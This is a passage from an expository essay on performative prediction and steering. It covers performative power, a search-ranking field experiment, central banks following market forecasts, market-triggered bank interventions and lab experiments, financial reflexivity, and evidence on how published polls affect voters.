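Costs, limits or saturation determine where a level agent stops. Suppose residents tire of messages, so that *m* messages a week produce an approval reading of 50 + 4*m* − *m*²/2 percent. If messages are free, the agent sends four a week and the reading is 58%. If each message costs the agent the equivalent of one point, it sends three and the reading is 57.5%. If the law allows only two, it sends two and the reading is 56%. If residents never tired and messages were free and unlimited, the agent would keep adding them until approval reached 100%.

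*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for a platform that chooses which users can observe which others. Users want to coordinate with one another but can't see how the platform selects what they observe. Revealing more about users with a strong inclination to act raises the total amount of action, and revealing more about those with a weak inclination lowers it. The total the platform can produce therefore lies between the totals from two extreme designs. The platform in the model aims for a particular level, but one that wanted as much action as possible would choose the extreme design with the higher total.

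### Performative power

How much an agent can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as

*P* = sup over actions *f* of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Here *z*(*u*) is the current data point for person *u*, *z_f*(*u*) is what that data point would be if the firm took action *f*, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between them. E is the expected value, and sup is the largest value that any available action can reach or approach. Suppose an available campaign would win over 3% of the city's residents and alienate 1%. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the average size of the change, counting both directions, is 0.04. *P* is therefore at least 0.04, even though the reading rises by only two points.

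An investigator can establish a lower bound on *P* by measuring the effect of any one action, without knowing the firm's objective or whether the firm pursues it successfully. But the investigator chooses which actions, people and outcomes to include, and a narrow choice can make a powerful firm look weak.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on historical data has a performative risk at most 4*L*_z*P* above the optimum, so a firm with little power *P* can't gain much by steering. The proof doesn't need convexity, so the result also holds for a level objective. An action that changes people's answers by at most *P* on average can't raise the average answer by more than *P*. With a power of 0.04 and current approval of 52%, no single action could take the reading above 56%. But the definition of power covers actions taken at one point in time, and a series of campaigns could raise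 the reading further.

Competition can reduce this power. Hardt and colleagues consider many identical firms, each influencing an equal share of the population. As the number of firms grows, the equilibrium approaches a stable point of the problem a single firm would face. A monopolist, or a group of firms acting together, would choose the performative optimum.

In the newsletter example, suppose ε is 0.7 and several newsletters each shape the views of an equal share of residents, while all residents rate all of them. A single newsletter goes to an extreme. With two, both can remain at the same extreme, since neither gains by moderating alone. With three, the only equilibrium is no slant, because each newsletter moves too few of its raters for slant to raise its rating. Competition then keeps the newsletters from steering the public, but each gets a rating of 0 when all three could have had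 0.2.

In another of their models, people adjust their behavior to get a favorable decision from a firm. If even two firms offer the same service, people switch freely, and neither firm accepts a loss, each firm's power falls to zero. The city has no such rival, since few residents will move away over a newsletter. A firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, because a common cutoff affects people close to it most. An AI agent that writes to each resident individually nearly has this ability.

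### A field experiment on search

In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured performative power in web search. They took their question from an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

The researchers built a Chrome extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each new search, it randomly left the page alone or changed it, for example by swapping two of the top three results or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from an initial test did not suggest that users noticed. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

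The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants, who made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behavior, and any clicks where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. The table shows what proportion of its clicks the top result lost under each change.

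| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| *All Google searches* | |
| One place down | 44% |
| Two places down | More than 50% |
| *Google searches with a shopping box* | |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| One place down, shopping box added | 53% |
| One place down, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

Searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of the clicks, so the last four figures are based on much less data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of whom arrive while the site is among the top two results. Such effects could let Google redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

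In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. The researchers infer that all the rankings they tested were close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would therefore support almost any of these orders once the engine had adopted it. The clicks did partly reflect quality, since Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than the original second or third result did there. But an engine would have to try different orders to detect this.

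The participants were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The Commission had found an effect of similar size in the UK for a drop of two places, which makes a large error less likely. The Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. The researchers deliberately tested mild changes, so all these figures are lower bounds on power.

The experiment has a more basic limitation for an agent that works on opinion. Its design assumes that how the results of one search are arranged doesn't affect what the user does in later searches, so it can detect a change in clicks but not a gradual change in views. *Platform-Induced Coordination* cites a 2023 field experiment in which the feed algorithm of the social network X did shift users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the effect persisted after the algorithm was turned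 off.

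## When people anticipate the agent: evidence from markets and central banks

The users in the search experiment didn't know anyone was rearranging their results. People in the retraining models likewise respond to what an agent has already done. Investors also respond to what they think a policymaker will do next, because they make money by guessing right. If the policymaker bases its decision on their prices or forecasts, those numbers already include guesses about the decision.

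### A central bank that follows forecasts

Private forecasters may know things about the economy that a central bank doesn't. A bank that wants 2% inflation could therefore tighten policy whenever forecasters predict more than 2% and loosen it whenever they predict less. Bernanke and Woodford studied whether this would work in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997).

Suppose, as a simplified example, that inflation will be 2 + *s* − *r* percent, where *s* is a disturbance that only the forecasters can see and *r* is how much the bank tightens. To keep inflation at 2%, the bank should choose *r* = *s*. But if it always did, the forecasters would predict 2% whatever the disturbance was. Their forecast would then contain no information about *s*, so the bank couldn't know which *r* to choose.

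In a rational-expectations equilibrium, people's expectations are correct on average, given how everyone (including the bank) behaves. Bernanke and Woodford show that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with any such equilibrium. Their model is more realistic than the example: prices adjust slowly, and shocks affect both supply and demand.

The bank could settle for getting inflation close to 2% by tightening *k* points for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 2%. Forecasters who know this rule expect inflation of 2 + *s*/(1 + *k*), so a larger *k* leaves less of the disturbance in place. But if their published forecast also contains a mistake they aren't aware of, the bank multiplies that mistake by *k*.

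| Strength of response, *k* | Inflation error left by a 1-point disturbance | Inflation error caused by a 0.1-point mistake in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 99 | 0.01 points | 9.9 points |

This is one reason to expect trouble from policies close to strict targeting, and Bernanke and Woodford also warn against such policies. They find that more general rules based on forecasts are prone to a different problem, indeterminacy, in which many equilibria are possible. In an extreme case, any forecast comes true because businesses raise prices by exactly the inflation they expect and the bank does nothing to offset this.

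Their remedy is for the bank to estimate the disturbance itself, using an explicit structural model (a set of equations for how the economy works). To survive the Lucas critique, these equations must still hold when policy changes. Several central banks work in roughly this way. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how those of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand construct their own projections, based on how they intend to set interest rates. Svensson and Woodford's *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting* (2005) concludes that a suitably designed rule of this general kind can achieve the best outcome for society. The original result is therefore an objection only to following other people's forecasts of the target.

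*Velocity Futures Markets* argues that a structural model is unnecessary. It proposes a market in which traders predict the ratio of next period's value of the policy goal to the current setting of the central bank's instrument. If the bank wants total spending of 105 and traders predict that each unit of money will support spending of 7, the bank supplies 15 units. The ratio varies with economic conditions even if spending always hits its target, so the traders' prediction stays informative. The idea is simplest to apply when the amount of money doesn't change the ratio.

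### Seeing its own reflection

In practice, central banks use market prices as one source of information among several. Morris and Shin (2005) caution that the better a bank has managed the market's beliefs, "the more the central bank will see merely its own reflection". Bernanke (2004) warned in a speech, *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, that trying to meet the market's expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". Mester (2020) repeated the warning in *Hall of Mirrors*.

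Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, put numbers on the problem in a small model. Each trader has some private information about the economy, and all of them have heard the same fashionable story about it. The bank has evidence of its own, such as unpublished surveys. It gives weight λ to the traders' average action and 1 − λ to its own evidence. If the traders mainly want to match the bank's decision, they lean toward the shared story, because each of them expects the others to do so and expects the bank to follow. The weight they give their private information is

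ξ = β(1 − *w*λ) / [α + β(1 − *w*λ)],

where α is the precision of the shared story, β is the precision of the private information, and *w* is how much traders care about matching the bank instead of being right about the economy. The table uses Morris and Shin's example, in which α = 1, β = 2 and *w* = 1, and the bank's own evidence is as precise as the shared story. The last column follows from their formula for the bank's loss.

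| Bank's weight on the market, λ | Traders' weight on private information, ξ | Bank's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Following the market completely is as bad as ignoring it. The best weight is 0.63, the performative optimum, but the bank can reach it only by committing to it in advance. If the bank instead takes the traders' behavior as given and picks the weight that fits it best, it ends up at 0.71, the stable point. Here the optimum comes from making the traders more informative, so most people would welcome this steering.

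Real evidence of the problem is harder to interpret. Morris and Shin point to inflation swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. The fixed rate came to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields, especially after 2014. One explanation is that traders expected a lower swap rate to lead to easier policy and bought bonds in anticipation. But as yields fell, the fixed payments may also have attracted investors who just wanted something similar to a bond.

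A market price can also be a poor measure of beliefs even without feedback from policy. Bernanke discussed how people often read the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US bonds as expected inflation. Compensation for risk widens that gap, by between 0.35 and 1 percentage points in most estimates, while the gap was narrowed by the protected bonds being harder to trade.

### A price that could mean two things

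Bank supervisors also use market prices, for instance to decide whether a bank needs help. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyzes what happens if traders know this.

Suppose a firm is worth θ without help. The traders know θ, but the regulator sees only the price. The regulator can add 30 to the firm's value and wants to do so whenever θ is below 50. If traders expect it to follow this rule, a firm worth 40 trades at 70, because the price includes the rescue. A firm worth 70 gets no help and also trades at 70. Every price from 50 to 80 could belong to a weak firm that will be rescued or a sound one that won't.

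A compromise, such as rescuing half the firms that trade at 70, would not produce an equilibrium. If firms worth 40 and 70 were equally likely to be rescued, investors would value them differently, so they wouldn't trade at the same price. Each value of θ would therefore need its own price in equilibrium. But the regulator could then work out θ from the price and follow its preferred rule, which would again put both firms at 70. This contradiction means no equilibrium exists. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some firms because they would lose money.

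The same difficulty doesn't arise if the intervention lowers the price, as when a regulator sells off a failing bank's assets to protect depositors. If intervention subtracts 30, firms worth less than 50 trade below 20 and the rest trade at 50 or more, so the regulator can tell the two groups apart by price alone.

When intervention raises the price, the outcome depends on what else the regulator knows. Suppose it has its own estimate of θ, which is wrong by at most κ in either direction. If κ is 10, the estimate for the firm worth 40 lies between 30 and 50, and the estimate for the firm worth 70 lies between 60 and 80. A price of 70 leaves only these two possibilities, and the estimate is enough to tell them apart. If κ is 20, an estimate of 55 is consistent with both firms. An equilibrium with the regulator's preferred rule exists if κ is below 15, half the value of the rescue, but not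 if κ is above it.

That equilibrium is the only one if κ is small enough. When κ is only slightly below the line, there can be other equilibria in which the regulator makes mistakes. With shares, it intervenes too often. Traders expect it to rescue some firms just above the cutoff, so the prices of those firms rise until they match the prices of firms just below it. The estimate isn't precise enough to tell the two groups apart, so the regulator does rescue some of the sounder firms. With debt, it intervenes too rarely.

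The traders in this model know θ perfectly, but their price is useful only to a regulator with information of its own. A bigger rescue makes the problem easier in one respect, because the two firms that share a price are then further apart. Bond and colleagues suggest other remedies, including tracking several securities, publishing the regulator's own information, and opening a prediction market where traders bet on whether the regulator will act.

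### Testing the theory with student traders

*An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory with 424 students in 34 sessions. Contingent capital is bank debt that converts into shares when the bank is in trouble. Every such bond issued by then used an accounting measure to trigger conversion, so there was no real-world evidence on price triggers.

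In each round, ten students traded an asset whose basic value the experimenters drew at random between $2 and $8. To create a reason to trade, the experimenters made the asset worth 60 cents less to four of the students, and no student knew which group they were in. Conversion raised the asset's value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others. It was the right decision when the basic value was below $5.

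Under a fixed trigger, conversion happened automatically if the median price was below $5. In other sessions, three more students acted as regulators. They saw the median price but not the basic value, and earned money for deciding correctly. The computer picked one of their three decisions at random and carried it out. The last arrangement added a prediction market, where traders first bought and sold tickets that paid $1 if a conversion took place. Everyone could see the ticket price.

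Theory predicted either no equilibrium or more than one in three of the four combinations without a prediction market. If conversion raised the value, there was no equilibrium for basic values between $3 and $5 with a fixed trigger, or between $3 and $7 with a regulator. If conversion lowered the value, a fixed trigger allowed more than one equilibrium for basic values between $5 and $7. At a basic value of $5.50, for example, traders would pay $5.50 if they expected no conversion, but if they expected one they would pay $3.50 and so cause it. Theory predicted neither problem when a regulator decided on conversions that lowered the value. The table gives the share of wrong decisions when the basic value was close to $5.

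| Arrangement | $4.40 to $4.99 | $5.00 to $5.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion raises value, fixed trigger | 58% | About 8% |
| Conversion raises value, regulator | 34% | 50% |
| Conversion lowers value, fixed trigger | 0% | 67% |
| Conversion lowers value, regulator | At least 7% | 45% |

The errors in the first three rows roughly match the theory, but the 45% in the last row was a surprise. When the basic value was slightly above $5, traders often marked the price down a little in case of a conversion. The theory rules out such prices, since traders should allow for the whole $2 or none of it. Regulators who saw these prices often wrongly concluded that they should convert.

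Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with circular reasoning. The 60-cent difference left some traders unsure which side of the cutoff they were on when the basic value was close to $5, and errors were much rarer further away. But this uncertainty can't explain everything. Without conversions, the median price was typically within 14 to 28 cents of the basic value. With value-raising conversions and a basic value just under $5, the gap grew by $1.41 under the fixed trigger and by $1.30 with a regulator.

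The prediction market only partly solved the remaining problem, although in theory it should have removed it. It made prices more accurate and, for value-raising conversions, significantly reduced wrong decisions in four of the six ranges of value that the researchers compared. It made no difference in the range from $5.00 to $5.59, where regulators had erred most. The average ticket there cost 52 cents, which gave the regulators almost no guidance. For value-lowering conversions, the market didn't significantly reduce errors in any range. Traders had to guess the decisions of regulators who were themselves looking to the traders for help.

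In *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion*, Davis and Prescott ran 12 further sessions to try to improve the regulators' performance. In half of them, a regulator who converted wrongly paid a penalty. When conversion lowered the value, wrong conversions just above $5 fell to about a third of their level under the fixed trigger. When conversion raised the value, the penalty mostly replaced wrong conversions with failures to help firms that needed it.

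In the other sessions, the regulators learned the true value half the time, and the traders didn't know when. When conversions raised value, the regulators did worse in the uninformed rounds than a fixed trigger would have done. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* explains that traders tended to behave as if the regulators always knew the value. This means that an agent that sometimes has good information can be worse off, the rest of the time, than one the public believes to be ignorant. The result doesn't contradict Bond and colleagues, whose regulator always has an estimate with a limited error.

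By the time of publication, the second experiment had grown to 18 sessions with 234 participants. One new treatment let regulators pay to wait for better information, and they did so too often. Across both experiments, the fixed trigger made fewer errors than the regulators when conversion raised the value. When conversion lowered the value, the regulators made fewer errors, except in sessions where they could wait, in which the two did about equally well.

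### Do financial theories make themselves true?

The investor George Soros made a much broader claim about markets in his 1987 book *The Alchemy of Finance*. He argued that people in a market try to understand it and also change it by acting on their beliefs, so a mistaken belief can alter the facts that would otherwise have corrected it. He called this two-way connection reflexivity.

One of his cases was the American conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a company earns $100, has 100 shares and trades at 20 times its earnings, or $20 a share. It buys a duller company that earns $50 and is priced at 10 times its earnings, or $500. It pays with 25 new shares. The combined company earns $150 on 125 shares, so earnings per share rise from $1.00 to $1.20 even though neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for growth have a reason to keep paying 20 times earnings, and the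 high share price makes the next purchase possible.

The mechanism is real, but Soros's general claim is hard to test because he doesn't specify when a boom will reinforce itself or when it will end. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie made the more specific claim that using an economic model can make the world more like the model, or sometimes less like it.

His main example is the Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, which gives the price of an option, the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. The one input nobody can observe directly is the share's volatility, or how much its price will fluctuate. Traders can use the formula to work back from an option's price to the volatility it implies. If the formula is right, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their set price.

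When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed widely from the values given by the Black-Scholes formula. Traders began carrying printed sheets of these values, buying options that looked cheap by the formula and selling those that looked expensive. By the late 1970s, prices typically deviated from the formula by only about 2%. MacKenzie thought the traders' use of the formula had helped narrow the gap. The formula may also have been a good description from the start, with prices approaching it as the exchange grew and trading became cheaper. There was no similar exchange where traders didn't have the formula, so the two explanations can't be tested by comparison.

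On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Since then, options that protect against large falls in the stock market have consistently cost more than the formula implies with a single volatility. Traders kept using the formula, mainly as a convenient way to quote prices, but their use of it didn't make it accurate again once they had seen a fall that its assumptions made almost impossible. MacKenzie also considered whether the theory had helped to undermine itself. Before the crash, many funds followed a strategy derived from the theory, which required them to sell as prices fell. How much their selling contributed to the crash is still in dispute.

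### How much trading is a reaction to other trading?

Some physicists have tried to measure reflexivity directly with a Hawkes process, a model in which events come from outside and each event can trigger more. If every price change triggers *n* others on average, one outside event leads to 1 + *n* + *n*² + ... = 1/(1 − *n*) price changes, and a fraction *n* of all price changes are reactions to earlier ones. An outside event produces about 1.4 price changes when *n* is 0.3 and about 3.3 when *n* is 0.7.

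In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted such a model to a heavily traded US stock index future. They estimated that outside information caused 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 onward. Automated trading was spreading over the same years.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract but allowed the influence of each event to fade much more slowly. They estimated that *n* stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. On this estimate, nearly all price changes were reactions to other price changes, and automation had made the reactions faster but hadn't increased their proportion.

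Filimonov and Sornette replied that the method can find feedback where there is none. They generated artificial data made of unrelated events and changed the average rate partway through. The fitted *n* came out near 1, although the true value was 0. An afternoon full of news can likewise look like traders reacting to one another. This objection is convincing against the estimates near 1, but changing conditions can also distort lower estimates, including Filimonov and Sornette's own, so I would be cautious about any particular percentage. A triggered price change also isn't necessarily mistaken, since traders who react to a price may be learning from it.

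### Forecasts that move prices

Trading algorithms turn forecasts into orders, and the orders can change the price that the algorithm was forecasting. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, compares an algorithm's error on past data, where it had no influence, with its error once people trade on it. In his example, a signal *H* predicts the next price change, apart from random noise. A forecaster predicts *cH*, and trading on that forecast reduces the effect of the signal, so the average price change becomes

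*H* − γα*cH*,

where α is how widely traders adopt the forecast and γ is how strongly their trades work against it. On past data the best forecast is *H* itself, with *c* = 1. The table compares it with a timid forecast of 0.25*H*, using Schmitt's values of 1.35 for γ and 0.25 for the variance of the noise.

| Adoption, α | Squared error of the forecast *H* | Squared error of the forecast 0.25*H* |
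|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

A test on past data would therefore favor the forecaster that does worse in a crowded market. At full adoption, a forecast of about 0.43*H* would be correct except for noise. But repeated refitting wouldn't reach that forecast, because the response has a slope of −1.35 and each correction would overshoot.

Schmitt also proves that data from a time when nobody acted on the forecast can't show how strong the feedback is. Random variation can, as with the city's forecast, at least over short periods and when the response is linear. His results are theoretical, but he connects them to evidence that published trading signals lose predictive power once they become well known. He also cites August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies lost money at the same time. Small traders have less to worry about, because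 a model that controls little money barely affects prices, however elaborate it is. Even a simple model may affect prices greatly if it controls a lot of money.

### From prices to opinion indexes

Residents can anticipate an agent too. Suppose the city promises to repair the roads in any district whose approval would otherwise be below 50%, and the promise adds 10 points. A reading of 55% could then come from a district at 45% that expects repairs or from one at 55% that doesn't. Like the regulator, the city can't tell which from the reading alone, but it could find out by inspecting the roads.

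The comparison is weaker in other respects. A share price reflects expected policy because a trader who ignores it loses money. Respondents to an approval survey report what they think now, and most don't know how the city will use their answers. Even those who do gain almost nothing by anticipating its decision correctly. Morris and Shin's traders set aside their private information because they want to match the central bank, and residents have no comparable reason to match the city. Consumer sentiment indexes are closer to prices, since they often include questions about the year ahead, and a betting market on the approval index would be closer still.

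Surveys are more exposed than markets to deliberate misreporting because a resident loses nothing by giving a false answer, whereas a trader who sells an asset worth 70 for 60 loses 10. If a district at 55% approval wants its roads repaired, six in every hundred respondents could bring the reading down to 49% by falsely reporting disapproval. One resident has little influence, but a neighborhood association that knows the rule could organize the misreporting. Surveys also have no equivalent of the day a bond pays out, which shows who was right.

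The agent's objective also matters. Bernanke and Woodford's central bank wants inflation at a target, and Bond and colleagues' regulator wants to rescue only weak firms, so both need the information in the market's number. If the regulator instead had a level objective, and a rescue cost it less than 30, it would rescue every firm. The price would always be θ + 30, which would reveal exactly how sound each firm was, but the regulator would have no use for that information.

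## How strongly polls, ratings and rankings move people

The earlier examples assumed slopes of 0.25 for the city's forecast and 0.3 for the bandwagon election. Experiments and real elections give some idea of how strongly people respond to published numbers. The slopes they suggest can be compared with 1, because several forecasts may confirm themselves if the slope is above 1 over part of the range.

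### Four effects that look alike

Suppose a poll puts candidate A ahead of B and C. In a bandwagon effect, A gains support because A is ahead. In an underdog effect, B or C gains support because they are behind. A turnout effect changes who votes without changing whom anyone prefers, as when A's supporters stay home because they think the race is won. In strategic voting, a supporter of C decides that C can't win and votes for B to stop A, or for A to stop B.

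These effects can produce the same result. A candidate who would have received 500 of 1,000 votes gets 52% if 20 people switch to that candidate, or if about 38 of the other candidates' supporters stay home. Turnout records help distinguish switching from staying home. A runoff between two candidates rules out strategic voting because there is no third candidate to abandon. Interviewing the same people before and after a poll shows how many switched in each direction.

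People also tend to expect their favorite candidate to win, so expecting a candidate to win and supporting that candidate would go together even if polls influenced nobody. The cleanest way to separate cause from effect is to show people numbers chosen at random.

Following a poll can be reasonable. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) models an election in which some voters know how able the candidates are and others don't. The uninformed voters treat a lead in the polls as a sign of ability, but a candidate may be ahead only because the public has moved toward that candidate's position on the issues. Because the uninformed voters can't tell which is the cause, they credit the leader with some extra ability, and the lead grows. In the city, residents who know little about its services could likewise take a high approval index as evidence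 that the services are good.

### Polls on public policy

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, directly measured how much people's support for a policy changes with the level of public support they are shown. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a national referendum: reducing US troops in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, the respondents saw a figure for public support of each policy, supposedly an average of the best available polls. The researchers had actually picked each figure at random from between 20% and 80%. The respondents then answered the original question again.

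People who saw 80% ended up about 8.1 points more favorable than people who saw 20%. Dividing by the 60-point difference gives a slope of about 0.14, with a range of 0.06 to 0.21 from sampling error alone. The slope was 0.23 for free trade, 0.10 for Afghanistan and 0.06 for public financing, but only the free trade result was statistically significant. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that opinions on free trade were easier to move because the issue didn't divide people by party and more people were unsure about it.

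Respondents with strong views moved least. In the fitted model, the slope is about 0.31 for someone who began at 50% and roughly zero for someone who began at 0% or 100%.

Suppose the city's residents had a slope of 0.14 and the city published each reading as its next forecast. A scandal that would otherwise lower approval by one point would eventually lower it by 1/(1 − 0.14), or about 1.2 points. If an agent with a level objective published 80 instead of an accurate 52, it would raise the reading by almost 4 points.

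People may also respond differently to good and bad news. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* describes a survey experiment in which the bandwagon effect was strongest when voters learned that a party was gaining support.

### Results announced before the voting ends

France provided an unusual test of what happens when voters already know the result. Until 2005, the whole country voted on Sunday, so its territories in the Americas and French Polynesia were still voting when television channels announced estimates of the mainland result. The estimates were usually within a fraction of a point for each candidate, and these territories had about 1.5% of the electorate. Since 2005, they have voted on Saturday, before anyone knows the result.

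France's western overseas territories used to vote after the mainland result was announced, until a reform moved their vote earlier. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared them with the eastern territories, which had always voted before the announcement. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 55% to 64% in the east and from 46% to 65% in the west, so the west gained about 10 points more. The researchers' main estimate is that knowing the result had lowered turnout by 11 points, and their other estimates range from 6 to 18. Parliamentary elections showed no significant change of this kind, which supports their explanation, because mainland results don't decide who will represent a territory in parliament.

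Morton and colleagues' evidence of bandwagon voting is much weaker. Before the reform, each extra point in the winner's mainland lead went with a 1.2-point larger lead in the western territories. After the reform, it went with a 4-point smaller lead there. But the second figure is based on only four mainland leads, from two elections with two rounds each. The difference between the two figures would mean that news of a 10-point mainland lead moved the western lead by 52 points, which is hard to believe. They also can't tell whether voters switched candidates or the loser's supporters stayed home.

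Other studies of early results have found smaller effects. In the 2017 French presidential runoff, Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before voting ended. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after the release. In the United States, where people in western states may hear eastern results before they vote, Morton and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Early studies of the 1964 election found barely any effect.

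### A 55% share or an 87% chance

Forecasters can describe the same election by a candidate's expected share of the vote or by the chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw an expected vote share, some the matching chance of winning, and some both. With the polling error the researchers assumed, a 55% share corresponded to an 87% chance.

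People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Part of the difference came from people confusing the two measures. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, about one in twelve gave almost the same number as the expected vote share. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that election administrators saw a need to explain that prediction-market odds are not polls or vote counts.

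In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game for money. Each player belonged to a team, could pay $1 to vote for it, and gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a forecast with a vote share and a chance of winning, which the researchers had set at random. Turnout was 3.4 points lower when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even than at even odds, and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away. The slope is about −0.17, but it relates turnout to the chance of winning, so it can't be compared directly with the slope for policy polls.

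A player trying to make as much money as possible would vote only if their chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%. Turnout would then collapse as soon as the forecast moved away from even. Instead, the players reacted gradually, which gives some support to the assumption of smooth responses in many of the convergence theorems.

Westwood and colleagues found no significant effect of the vote share, but people may still have responded to it. Voting fell by an estimated 0.13 points for each point the share moved away from an even split. This is close to the estimate for the chance of winning, but far less precise because the vote shares varied only between 40% and 60%.

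Lower turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more. Suppose 60% of each candidate's supporters would normally vote, and the leader would get 55%. An 87% chance of winning is 37 points from even, so the slope implies that turnout would fall by about 6.3 points. The leader would still get 55% if turnout fell equally on both sides, but about 52% if it fell only among the leader's supporters. This would look like an underdog effect, although nobody had changed their mind. In the game, players on the leading and trailing teams didn't react differently. But Westwood and colleagues found that websites with such forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences in 2016, so the effect on turnout may have been uneven that year.

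Real voters don't always notice information about a race. Westwood and colleagues review field experiments in which researchers told people that an election was close. Telephone calls raised turnout among the people they reached, but postcards had no detectable effect, possibly because many recipients never read them.

### Momentum in the 1980 primaries

The largest estimate comes from the 1980 race for the Republican presidential nomination, in which many voters barely knew the candidates. George Bush unexpectedly won the first contest, the Iowa caucuses, in January and gained more than 20 points in the polls within ten days. *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns* (Bartels, 1985) used national surveys to estimate how much of this kind of support came from the belief that a candidate would win.

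For an undecided Republican, each extra point in the perceived chance that Bush would be nominated raised the chance of preferring him by about 1.18 points. The equivalent figure for President Jimmy Carter among Democrats was 0.38. By April, when both nominations were nearly settled, the figures had fallen to 0.09 for Carter and 0.01 for Ronald Reagan, by then the Republican front-runner.

These estimates come from a statistical model, not an experiment. To separate the effect of expectations on preferences from wishful thinking, in which preferences shape expectations, Bartels assumed that media exposure, education, sex and race affected preferences only through whom people expected to win. If that assumption is wrong, so are the estimates. Leaving out wishful thinking would have made the figure for Bush twice as large and the one for Carter seven times as large. Even with the correction,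 sampling error puts the figure for Bush anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.6.

The pattern resembles the S-shaped election, where the response was strong near an even race and weak near a landslide. It may also explain why candidates lose momentum. Bartels notes that Bush's rise slowed during the primaries, as Carter's had in 1976, whereas simple models of momentum predict that a gaining candidate will keep gaining. He suggests that the press and the public may lose interest in who is ahead and turn to the candidates' policies.

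### Evidence for the underdog

Some studies find that polls help trailing candidates. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Indian states that banned the publication of polls at different times, which found that trailing parties had more support where polls were available. Several older experiments also found larger underdog effects than bandwagon effects.

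Lammers and colleagues argue that the bandwagon and underdog effects can both be present and cancel out. If 3% of voters switch to the leader and 3% switch away, the totals don't change, although 6% of voters have responded to the poll. They therefore followed about 1,000 Polish voters individually through the 2019 parliamentary election. People who did worse on a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to move to a leading party, and people who cared more about equal outcomes were more likely to move to a trailing one. The researchers confirmed in two simulated elections, one in the United States and one in the European Union, that low expertise increased the bandwagon effect and concern for fairness increased the underdog effect. The expertise result fits Cukierman's model, in which uninformed voters use the polls as evidence.

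Lammers and colleagues describe an analysis of Brazil's 2018 presidential election as particularly strong evidence for a bandwagon effect. Problems with fingerprint readers delayed voting at some polling stations, and people still in line learned how the count was going. In the runoff, where strategic voting was impossible, the leader's share was about 12 points higher on voting machines that stayed open past the announcement of early results, after adjusting for differences such as voters' age and education.

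This number is probably too large to be the effect of the announcement alone, because each machine's total also includes everyone who voted earlier in the day. If a quarter of a machine's voters had heard the results, the leader would have needed about 47 extra points among them to raise the total by 12, which is implausible in a polarized runoff. The affected machines were also concentrated in particular regions, so some other difference between regions probably explains part of the gap.

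### Upvotes and download counts

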